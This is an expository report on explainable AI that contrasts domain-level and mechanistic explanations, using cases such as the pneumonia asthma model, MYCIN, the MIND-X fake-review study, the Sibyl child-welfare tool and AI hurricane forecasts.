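# Domain-level and mechanistic explanations of AI models for their users

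## What is the difference between explaining a model through its domain and explaining its mechanism?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to tell people why an AI model produced its output. It has two broad approaches. A domain-level explanation gives the reasons for the output in terms of the model's subject, such as diseases, loans, storms or chess positions. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that caused the output, such as the terms of an equation or the activations of a neural network, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A model's users, meaning the people who act on its output or are affected by it, usually know more about the subject than about the computation. Developers and auditors more often need an explanation of the computation itself because they have to find faults in it.

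The distinction is older than today's models. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could explain a recommendation by retracing the rules that led to it. As Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, the computer scientist William Swartout argued in 1983 that explaining what a program does differs from justifying it, because justifying it requires the knowledge used to build it. In a model trained on data, no one chose each rule for a reason, so someone has to work out afterwards whether the model's steps make sense in the domain.

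### The pneumonia model

A well-known case from medicine shows how far the two kinds of explanation can differ. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another system learned rules that people could read, including that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe the reverse, but the pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive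 care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. The network had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the researchers knew several ways to correct that, but they could not tell what else it had learned. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low risk, which would have favoured sending them home.

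Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project, with 46 features for each patient. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and it is simply a sum:

s = b + Σ tⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ tᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each t converts one feature of the patient, or a pair of features, into a positive or negative number of points, and b is a baseline. The total s is the log-odds of death, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it into a probability. A baseline of −2.197 corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. The term for asthma is negative. If it were −0.3, to take an illustrative value, a patient whose other terms added up to zero would go from a 10% risk to about 7.6%.

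Suppose a doctor asks why one asthmatic patient has such a low risk score. A colleague who knows the hospital could give a domain explanation, which is that asthmatics in the data did well because they reached intensive care quickly. Someone who had only watched the model's outputs could describe its behaviour and say that it gives patients with asthma a lower risk than patients whose records are otherwise the same. Someone who had the equation could explain the mechanism, in which the asthma term subtracts 0.3 from a sum that the formula then converts into a probability. For the neural network, a mechanistic explanation would have to trace how the asthma input changed the activations from layer to layer, and the project had no such explanation.

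These answers rest on different evidence. Anyone can read the asthma term off the model. The intensive care explanation came from doctors who thought about the rule and found it credible. In a later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls them saying that the pattern was "probably" true, and adds that another cause may be that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana, write only that researchers "suspect" that asthma patients received care earlier. The explanation in terms of the world is therefore the least certain of the three, though it is the most useful to a doctor.

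The case is easier than most because an additive model's internal parts already have medical names, so describing its behaviour is nearly the same as explaining its mechanism. In a neural network these are separate tasks, because no single part may correspond to asthma. An explanation that uses medical terms is therefore domain-level only if it makes a claim about the subject rather than about the model's internal steps.

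### Three things called "domain-level"

An explanation answers a why-question, and *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) follows philosophers of science in separating what is explained from what explains it. Applying this distinction to the pneumonia model shows that people use "domain-level" for answers to three different questions.

Explaining a model through its domain means answering a question about the world, such as why asthmatic patients survived more often. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) distinguishes understanding such a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its outputs. A person can understand one without understanding the other.

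Another question is why the doctor should accept this particular output. The answer is a justification, which Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines as an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the system reached it. For a pneumonia patient, it might cite a normal temperature and an unremarkable breathing rate. Engineers can link such evidence to the prediction. For example, *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence* (2021) presents a clinical model that produces a risk estimate along with medically relevant evidence, using a probabilistic model to keep the two consistent. Without such a link, a justification can diverge from the prediction, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, warns that relying heavily on justifications can end in persuasion. A doctor could agree with everything in the justification without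 learning that the asthma term had lowered the patient's predicted risk below the threshold for admission.

We can answer the remaining question, what the model tends to do, by describing its behaviour in domain terms, such as "this model scores asthmatics as lower risk". This is a claim about the model, even though it uses medical terms.

Confusing these answers is dangerous because an explanation of the world can be true while the model remains unsafe to use. The intensive-care explanation is a reason to distrust the low score when deciding whether to admit a patient, since the low risk depends on care that the decision might withhold. But because the explanation makes a bizarre rule seem sensible, a doctor who hears it may conclude that the score is sound. Caruana adds that the same model would serve an insurer well, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will survive given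 the care they actually receive, and for that purpose asthma does predict survival.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, attribute the problem to the question people used the model to answer. The original team wanted to know how likely a patient was to survive if sent home, but the data could show how likely the patient was to survive with usual inpatient care. The team openly stated its assumption that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients. For asthmatics they were far apart. Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model with exposing the problem but object to fixing it by editing the asthma term by hand. Wang and colleagues later made such an edit with a physician, setting the effect of asthma to zero, and called it a step in the right direction that needed further experiments.

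The objection seems right. Every term in the model is based on data from patients who received the usual care, and a physician can correct only the terms that look odd. Caruana and colleagues found two more such terms, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the score. Doctors would not have noticed a term that treatment had distorted in a direction they expected. Still, discovering the problem and its scale required someone who could read the model and also knew how hospitals treat asthma.

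### The chain from world to model to explanation

A small piece of notation keeps these claims apart. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write f for the true relation in the world between inputs and outcomes, h for the model, and g for the explanation of the model:

f ← h ← g

The arrows point from each item to the thing it approximates. Training makes h approximate f, and an explanation method makes g approximate h. Reliability depends on how well h approximates f. Whether g describes h correctly is a separate question, and someone who knows nothing about pneumonia can check it.

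The intensive-care story is a claim about f. The behaviour description and the mechanistic account are both versions of g, and a more detailed g is still an account of the model, whatever it may suggest about the world. A justification does not fit neatly on the chain, because it offers facts about the patient to support one output of h and may involve no g at all. In this notation, Lasko and colleagues' complaint is that the model approximated one relation in the world, survival with hospital care, when the admission decision needed another, survival at home.

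### What makes an explanation good

Four qualities recur in the literature, and writers often run them together.

- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually relies on or computes. Fidelity, the rate at which predictions made from the explanation match the model's outputs, is one test of it.
- **Intelligibility** is the degree to which the intended user can understand the explanation and use it.
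- **Plausibility** is how convincing the explanation seems, whether or not it is faithful.
- **Domain validity** is whether the explanation's claims about the subject agree with accepted knowledge of that subject.

Meske and colleagues make similar distinctions, with separate entries for factual truth and for whether an explanation supports a responsible decision. The asthma case shows that an explanation can have some of the four qualities and lack others. The table lists four statements a doctor might hear about the same low score, assuming the score would not have been low without the asthma term.

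| What the doctor hears | Faithful to the model? | Intelligible? | Plausible to a doctor? | Valid as medicine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Asthma lowers this patient's risk." | Yes, as a report of the model | Yes | No | No |
| "The score is low because temperature and breathing are normal." | No, it hides the deciding factor | Yes | Yes | Yes, these are good signs |
| A printout of every weight and activation in the neural network | Yes | No | Hard to judge | Makes no medical claim |
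| "Asthmatics in the data got intensive care quickly." | Makes no claim about the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

The statement about temperature and breathing is the worst of the four and the one a doctor is least likely to question. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, argue that an invented explanation can mislead and so be worse than none. The printout, by contrast, is accurate but useless. It is an example from Sheh and Monteath (2018), who point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that any neural network can be inspected in this way. The researchers noticed the danger because of the bare asthma rule, which no doctor would believe as medicine. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) makes the general point that an explanation of a model can be complete and valid even when the model is wrong about the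 world.

A simplified explanation can still be faithful. Meske and colleagues allow a designer to leave out steps and secondary factors if what remains is true of the model, but they rule out any reason the model did not use. By that test, "the score is low mainly because of asthma" is an acceptable shortening of a sum with 56 terms, provided that asthma contributed most. The temperature explanation fails this test because it gives the wrong reason.

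### What the main methods give a user

Explanation methods differ in the kind of g they produce.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. For a recommended drug dose, the scores might be age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, and kidney function +0.15. The user learns which inputs affected the recommendation and in which direction, but little about how the model combined them.

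A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got a refused loan approved. It gives the user something to act on or dispute, but doesn't show how the rest of the model works.

*Concept-based explanations* report how strongly a model's output responds to ideas that people already have, such as a type of lesion in a scan. They suit images and text, where single pixels or words mean little on their own. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) describes that difficulty in detectors of fake product reviews. The words that an explanation highlights tend to reflect correlations the detector learned, whereas people judge a review by its coherence, detail and apparent motive.

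A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown to users in its place. It may be a decision tree that imitates a whole neural network or, as in the widely used method LIME, a small model that is accurate only for inputs close to one case. Users can read the surrogate, but it may reach the same answers as the complex model in a different way.

A *circuit analysis* identifies the internal components of a network that carry out part of the computation and tests what each does. It is the only one of the five methods that is fully mechanistic. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* sets a similar standard, requiring an explanation to identify a specific part of the model, state a readable hypothesis about its function, and give evidence for that hypothesis. Attribution scores alone would not qualify, though they could serve as evidence.

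### What users want to do

Whether a person needs a domain-level or a mechanistic explanation depends on the task. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) divides explanations by role: developers get insight into algorithms, domain experts get explanations of behaviour that fit professional standards, and end users get outcomes they can act on. This is a reasonable first sorting, but one person can have several tasks. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times. Four purposes cover most of what users want from an explanation.

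Some users have to decide a case. The doctor at the admissions desk needs to know whether the score is relevant to this patient and this choice. A warning that the model assumes usual hospital care would help more than the value of any term in the model. Meske and colleagues interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and found that none expressed a wish to understand how the algorithms worked; they wanted help with the task at hand. The sample is tiny, and the work observed was care and record-keeping, so the study is weak evidence about people with other purposes.

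Others want to *contest a decision*. A patient sent home, or an applicant refused a loan, needs the actual reasons behind the decision, because objecting to a reason that played no part in it won't help them. Winikoff and colleagues list the forms such questions take, including "why not?", "what if?" and "how to be?", the last meaning what change in the inputs would produce a given outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that a decision based on a model needs two kinds of justification, one for the reliability of the output and one for the fairness and legitimacy of the decision. An asthmatic patient could challenge the pneumonia score on reliability alone.

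A third group wants to *learn the subject*. A medical student cares about f and has no special interest in h. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would mislead that student into thinking that asthma protects people, unless a teacher explained the role of intensive care.

Finally, a user may have to *judge whether to trust the system* on cases nobody has seen yet. The researchers of the 1990s had to do this when they rejected their most accurate model. They could not have learned how it would score pregnant women from a sound explanation of one patient's score. Sheh and Monteath hold that work on compliance and accidents requires explanations drawn from the model's own decision process. They accept a plausible after-the-fact story for an ordinary user who is surprised by a robot's choice of route, but warn that the user may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been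 given.

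## How are explanations in the user's own terms built?

An explanation can describe the process a model used to reach its decision, or it can be a plausible story composed afterwards. Which kind users get depends on how engineers built the system, and most of all on what the component that writes the explanation receives from the component that made the decision. Engineers first faced this choice with expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules supplied by specialists.

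### Reciting the rules

MYCIN diagnosed infections by working backwards from a goal, such as finding the organism behind a case of meningitis. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules:

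- Rule 343 concludes that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395 concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543 treats corticosteroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis and only circumstantial evidence, as a sign that *E. coli* (with a weight of 0.4) or certain other bacteria may be the cause.

The command HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, MYCIN cited Rule 395 and the last question it had asked before reaching that conclusion.

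MYCIN needed no medical understanding to give these answers. When a user asked WHY, it searched its own records to find which rule contained the current goal and what that rule drew a conclusion about. The explanations were faithful because MYCIN printed the same rules it ran.

Clancey discovered how little MYCIN's rules explained when he worked on GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from them. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. This is because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule mentions neither effect. MYCIN could apply the rule without these intermediate steps because they are the same for every child, but a student needs them to understand the rule, or just to remember it.

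The true answer to some questions had no medical content. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Rule 535 concerned alcoholism and Rule 543 concerned steroids. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the only correct answer was that 535 comes before 543.

Clancey reports that physicians, too, very often failed to explain why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took. It was also unclear where an explanation should stop, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. Clancey's answer was that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know. Most people are content to hear that the drug discolours teeth, because they don't need to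 ask why that is bad.

In diagnosis, the familiar pattern is the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. A demonstration program restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in this course. For a rule linking alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

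Clancey doubted that MYCIN could simply be rewritten to reason through these steps and then display them, because doctors often cannot confirm the steps directly. They may infer how bacteria entered the body from the diagnosis, rather than the reverse. A causal account helps to teach an association or to check that a finished diagnosis makes sense, but it can be an inefficient way to reach one. If Clancey is right, a good explanation for a student will contain steps that the program never used in its diagnosis, so an engineer cannot recover them by tracing the program more carefully.

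Two other projects put more knowledge into the expert system itself. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes how Swartout used an automatic programmer to build an expert system from recorded principles of the domain, which preserved the justification for each rule. Wick thought the explanations were excellent but best suited to the engineers who maintain such systems. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN that could answer WHY and HOW questions about its strategy, or its plan for deciding what to consider next.

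By 1995 there were three types of explanation: a trace of the rules, a justification for them, and an account of the strategy. That year Ye and Johnson compared all three in a laboratory experiment with twenty practising auditors, who judged the output of a simulated auditing system. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their views the most. This fits Clancey's complaint about bare traces. But the experiment measured acceptance, and a good justification could presumably make auditors more willing to accept a wrong conclusion too.

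### Reconstructive explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, treated explaining as a problem in its own right rather than as editing a trace of the system's reasoning. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information. They developed the idea in a longer paper, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), where they objected that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it.

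The expert system first solves the problem, producing what Wick calls the line of reasoning. A second problem-solver then receives the conclusion and some elements of that reasoning, and uses its own knowledge of the domain to search for plausible connections between them. Finally, the second problem-solver presents these connections as a separate line of explanation, which may follow a different order and include facts the expert system never used.

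For MYCIN's steroid rule, for example, the explainer would receive one finding, that the patient takes steroids, and one conclusion, that *E. coli* may be the cause of the infection. From medical knowledge, it could add that steroids weaken the immune response, which makes the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body, including *E. coli*. A doctor can follow this reasoning and check it against a textbook, but MYCIN used none of these intermediate steps to reach its conclusion.

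Wick defends the method by comparing it with how human experts explain their decisions. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem, so they fill the gaps with other knowledge, including from textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why their explanations are good. The comparison is also a warning, because an expert who fills gaps this way can sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision.

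Wick goes further and proposes that when a system's reasoning is too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable approach to the same problem. The explanation might then have little in common with the system's reasoning except the conclusion. It would justify that conclusion, but a user who took it for the system's own reasoning would be mistaken.

However, an explainer with independent knowledge has an advantage, because its failure to find a connection is informative. Wick suggests that trying to justify the rules a system has learned from experience might reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project is the kind of case he had in mind. An explainer with ordinary medical knowledge would find nothing to connect asthma with a lower risk of death. If it were allowed to report this, a doctor would know to look more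 closely. But if it always had to produce an explanation, it could hide the bad rule by passing over asthma and citing the patient's normal temperature.

### MIND-X and fake reviews

Language models have made the second problem-solver much easier to build because they have broad knowledge of most subjects and write fluently. Naveed and colleagues propose a six-step method, MIND-X, that uses a language model in this role. They tried it out on fake product reviews.

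1. Engineers choose or train a classifier. The team used ChatGPT 5.0, which labelled each review as real or fake and explained the label at the same time.
2. Researchers find out how users judge such cases. Ten people, all with university degrees, thought aloud while they examined real and fake reviews. They tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned a drawback, and to distrust contradictions, repeated urging to buy and studio-quality photos.
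3. Designers turn these cues into a prompt for a language model. The prompt asks for the verdict first and then for at least two or three chains, each of which names a cue, states how people perceive it and explains how it influenced the verdict.
4. Designers decide what the explanations should achieve. The team chose understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, support for decisions and persuasiveness.
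5. A second prompt adapts the account to its audience. It receives the output of step 3 without the review, and asks for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper in a hurry.
6. People from the target group evaluate the result.

The finished explanation for one toy review included these details: the reviewer had bought the toy for a daughter at Christmas and also for a son's birthday, the praise was generic, and the grammar was awkward. The conventional explanation was the review's text with individual words highlighted.

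Very little in this process ties the explanation to the classifier's actual grounds. The step 3 prompt does tell ChatGPT to base its verdict on cues of this sort, and since the same model does both jobs, a cue that it mentions may well have influenced the verdict. But no step checks whether it did, and Naveed and colleagues state that the prompt does not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. (A later section discusses how well language models can explain their own answers.)

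The team also invokes the concept bottleneck, a design in which a model first detects concepts that people understand and then must compute its prediction from those concepts alone. In MIND-X, this restriction applies only to the second prompt, which rewrites reasons ChatGPT has already given, so the verdict itself could be based on anything in the review.

The cues do not reliably identify fake reviews, as some interviewees recognised. One had believed that fakes were long and polished until the correct answers showed otherwise. The same feature can also support either verdict. Interviewees were suspicious of too much detail, but the explanation for a long, genuine review of a laptop case presents its many details as signs of a real customer.

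One of the six explanations in the evaluation gets the product wrong. Participants read that they were choosing an e-book, but part of the explanation for why the review is fake is that it never mentions the Kindle's screen or battery life. The review was fake, and its repeated sentences were good evidence of that, so a reader could easily miss the mistake.

### What the 166 participants preferred

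For the evaluation, Naveed and colleagues recruited online shoppers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and kept the 166 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw the two explanations side by side for six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (word highlighting much better) to +2 (prose much better). The effect size in the table is the mean divided by the standard deviation, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

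| Measure | Mean preference for prose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Support for the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Participants clearly preferred the prose, but the results in the table overlap too much to count as six separate findings. The correlation between satisfaction and understandability was 0.99, and trust and decision support were almost as closely linked. Only mental effort was somewhat less correlated with the other measures. People seem to have formed one overall impression and expressed it in most of their answers.

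Why they preferred it is less clear. The study compared sentences ChatGPT wrote using cues from the interviews with words highlighted in colour. It did not test sentences ChatGPT wrote without those cues, which might have scored just as well, so the results cannot show that studying users' reasoning made the difference. The two explanations also concerned different classifiers, because the highlighting came from an earlier system built to detect fake reviews.

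A more important limitation for anyone who wants to rely on such explanations is that ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, so no participant saw a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict. A system instructed to be convincing should score well on trust and persuasiveness whether or not its verdicts are correct. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only perceptions, and didn't test whether the explanations were faithful or how they affected what shoppers do. Evidence on people's decisions comes later in the report.

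They call the underlying difficulty an "epistemic double bind". An explanation that is faithful to the model may mean nothing to its users, while one that makes sense to them may be only loosely connected to what the model did. They propose judging explanations by two standards. "Model-fit" is whether the explanation lets people understand and check the system's decision procedure, and "world-fit" is whether it links the decision to evidence they can assess for themselves.

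Participants' comments suggest that both standards are necessary. Some treated an explanation as information about the review, others treated it as information about the AI, and many combined the two. Those who assumed that the list of cues showed the AI's reasoning were relying on a connection between the two that nobody had tested.

"Double bind" fits models whose inputs are single words or pixels, but it is too strong as a general description, because the pneumonia equation was exact and doctors could read it.

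### "Why does this make sense?"

Meske and colleagues call the approach "Explanatory AI". Its guiding question is "Why does this make sense?", whereas conventional methods explain how the algorithm decided. It can translate a decision model's output for the user, or work on its own to explain the subject.

The question's wording is a problem because it assumes that the recommendation makes sense. A system built to answer it will look for reasons to support the recommendation, such as the normal temperature that hid the role of asthma in the pneumonia case.

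Meske and colleagues try to prevent this with five criteria: plausibility, domain validity, truthfulness, actionability (the explanation supports a responsible decision) and fidelity (it matches the evidence it is supposed to represent). They require fidelity, truthfulness and domain validity no matter how plausible the explanation is.

The requirements for fidelity depend on whether the system explains a separate decision model or works alone. If it explains a separate model, the factors it presents as decisive must have decided that model's output. If it works alone, its claims must be traceable to its sources. Neither requirement concerns the inner workings of the language model that writes the explanation. That is reasonable when one model decides and another explains. But in the fake-review study the same model did both, so a faithful explanation would have had to describe that model's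 inner workings.

Under the proposal, a system that cannot verify an explanation should by default withhold it, mark it as unverified or show the source material instead. Where the stakes are high, it should wait for a person to confirm the explanation. An explainer that followed this rule could report that it found no good reason, as reconstructive explanation requires. In one mock-up of how checking might look, the screen warns that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding, and supports the warning with a drug database and the patient's latest blood-clotting result. Neither users nor outside experts have evaluated any of the mock-ups.

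The evidence behind the design is thin. Besides the six nursing staff, the team interviewed six AI experts from its own professional network. The nursing staff asked for plain language, videos and help with wording their records, but these requests reveal little about what a nurse would need when a recommendation looks wrong. The researchers also noted that some users felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic. This is as much a reason for designers to be cautious about such explanations as a reason to use them. One expert warned that the risk keeps rising as explanations move away from the model's numbers, because nobody knows where the information comes from.

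### Sibyl and the language of child welfare

An explanation can use the user's vocabulary and still report what the model computed. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for social workers in Colorado who screen reports of possible child abuse to decide which to investigate. A regression model with 461 features estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Three teams of screeners who saw only the score in a simulated session didn't trust it. They tended to disregard it when it contradicted their own view, and one team wanted to know how the model had arrived at it.

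The researchers had already watched the screeners at work. A team spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it listing "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weighing them against each other. Sibyl's main screen imitates this habit. It uses SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. For a linear model whose features are treated as independent, the calculation is simple:

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

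Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, βᵢ is its weight in the model, xᵢ is its value for this child, and x̄ᵢ is its average. As an invented example, suppose each earlier referral adds 0.2 to the output and the average child has five. For a child with two earlier referrals, the contribution would be 0.2 × (2 − 5) = −0.6, which the screen would list as a protective factor.

Most of the remaining design work concerned wording and selection. The designers renamed "features" to "factors" and avoided the terms "positive" and "negative", because a positive contribution to a risk score indicates something bad for the child. The screen states that the child does not have siblings, rather than marking "child has siblings" as false. Where several yes-or-no features recorded one fact, such as the child's age group, the designers merged them and added up their contributions, which leaves the total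 unchanged. Screeners see the ten largest factors and can ask for the rest.

Thirteen screeners used the tool to complete 73 case analyses, based on real case descriptions with altered names and artificial data. They marked the list of factors as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, a display of earlier cases with the same score in 20.5%, and a page for trying out "what if" changes in 16.4%. They never marked the ranking of factors across all cases as helpful. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience gave similar answers, with 90.7% for the list of factors.

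Zytek and colleagues conclude that screeners mostly wanted explanations that were accurate about the case at hand, and had almost no interest in learning about the model itself. The screeners did lack interest in the model in general, but the list they preferred still describes the model, since each entry gives a feature's effect on the score. The study shows that screeners preferred familiar words and information about the current case. It gives no reason to think they would have accepted factors the model had not used.

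The ratings also don't show whether the tool improved anyone's judgement, because helpfulness was self-reported and the researchers did not measure the quality of the decisions. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their intuition.

One complaint shows the value of keeping the explanation tied to the model. A participant noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents appeared as a large protective factor, and could not imagine how that would protect a child. Like the asthma rule, this was a strange result that someone who knew the subject could spot. An explainer instructed to be convincing would probably have left it out.

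The complaint also shows that the term "protective factor" was misleading. To a social worker, a protective factor is something that makes abuse less likely. In the model, missing dates were only associated with a lower predicted chance of removal from home, perhaps because of how the county keeps its records. By borrowing the screeners' term, the designers made a statement about the model look like a statement about the family. The screeners similarly feared that people might misread the "what if" page as advice about causes.

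### How much the explainer receives

These systems all use the language of the subject, but they differ in how much of the model's reasoning reaches the component that writes the explanation, and in how much that component adds.

| System | What the explainer receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The rules that the program ran | English wording |
| Sibyl | The contribution of each feature | The screeners' terms and a shorter list |
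| Reconstructive explanation | The conclusion and some elements of the reasoning | Connections from knowledge of the domain |
| Explanatory AI with a decision model | The factors that decided the output, if the design works as intended | Domain knowledge suited to the user |
| MIND-X, as tested | The verdict, with no measure of what produced it | Reasons based on cues that users recognise |
| Explanatory AI on its own | Nothing, since there is no decision to explain | The whole explanation, from its sources |

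Passing on more of a model's reasoning makes it possible to check an explanation, but doesn't guarantee that it's good. MYCIN passed on all of its reasoning, but its explanation for not giving tetracycline to young children still left out that the drug stains developing teeth. With a neural network, engineers may have nothing to pass on that has a name in the user's field. An explainer that receives the right factors can still add a wrong one, so someone has to compare the finished text with what the model supplied.

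Designers can at least keep the two kinds of content apart on the screen. For the tetracycline rule, a program could print the age limit as the reason for its advice and, under a separate label, the medical reason for that limit. A doctor would then know that the age limit came from the program and the warning about teeth came from a textbook.

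## Can a description of a model's observed behaviour stand in for an explanation?

Designers who worry about giving users a false account of a model's reasoning can instead describe what the model tends to do on kinds of case that users recognise, as in "this model scores asthmatics as lower risk". Anyone with the model's past outputs and the true outcomes can check such a behaviour description. Weather forecasting is a good field for judging how far these descriptions can replace explanations, because forecasters routinely compare predictions with what happened. AI weather models trained on decades of past weather now compete with models that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere.

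### One finding at three levels of detail

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. A one-line rule for using the 2025 version would be to trust it on where a hurricane will go, but not on how strong it will be. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), a report from the Miami broadcaster Local 10, supports this rule. In the 2025 season, AIFS predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but it predicted intensity no better than a simple baseline.

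A more detailed description gives the size of the error by region. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, compared forecast and observed maximum winds for 70 storms in 2025, averaging over forecasts made from 12 hours to seven days ahead. They also trained a correction on AIFS's errors from 2016 to 2024 and applied it to the 2025 storms.

| Region | Mean wind error of AIFS (knots) | After correction |
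|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | −39.7 | −4.0 |
| East Pacific | −31.8 | −2.5 |
| Southern Hemisphere | −24.9 | −9.7 |
| West Pacific | −22.3 | +1.5 |
| North Indian Ocean | −10.9 | +0.1 |

Worldwide, the forecasts were off by an average of 28.9 knots. The average signed error was −28.8 knots, so nearly all the error came from forecasts that were too weak. The correction reduced the average size of the error to 10.8 knots using AIFS's forecasts and observations of the storms, without using anything from inside the AIFS network. A good record of a model's errors can therefore be enough to correct most of the error.

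Lead time, or how far ahead a forecast looks, can matter as much as region. The US National Hurricane Center publishes errors by lead time for a different AI model, from Google DeepMind. The table gives average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: official forecast | East Pacific: DeepMind | East Pacific: official forecast |
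|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 87.3 | 111.9 |

"DeepMind's model beats the official track forecast" fits most of these numbers, but the advantage disappears by the fifth day in the Atlantic and is largest on the fifth day in the East Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, so the pattern may not last. The rule about intensity applies to AIFS but not to AI models in general, since the Atlantic wind errors of DeepMind's model were close to those of the official forecast at most lead times. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model kept pace again in the 2026 season up to September 6.

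The most detailed version of the finding states when the error arises and why. AIFS does worst during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. In those cases its forecasts were 71.1 knots too low on average. Allen and colleagues give two causes. The model divides the world into cells of about 0.25 degrees, or 28 kilometres, which is too coarse for the inner core of a storm. Its training also favours blurred forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, explain that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the possible outcomes. If Y is the uncertain outcome and a is the forecast, the expected squared error is

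E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

and it is smallest when a equals the mean, E[Y]. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach 60 or 120 knots. The best forecast by this measure is 90 knots, which will certainly be wrong and leaves out the dangerous possibility.

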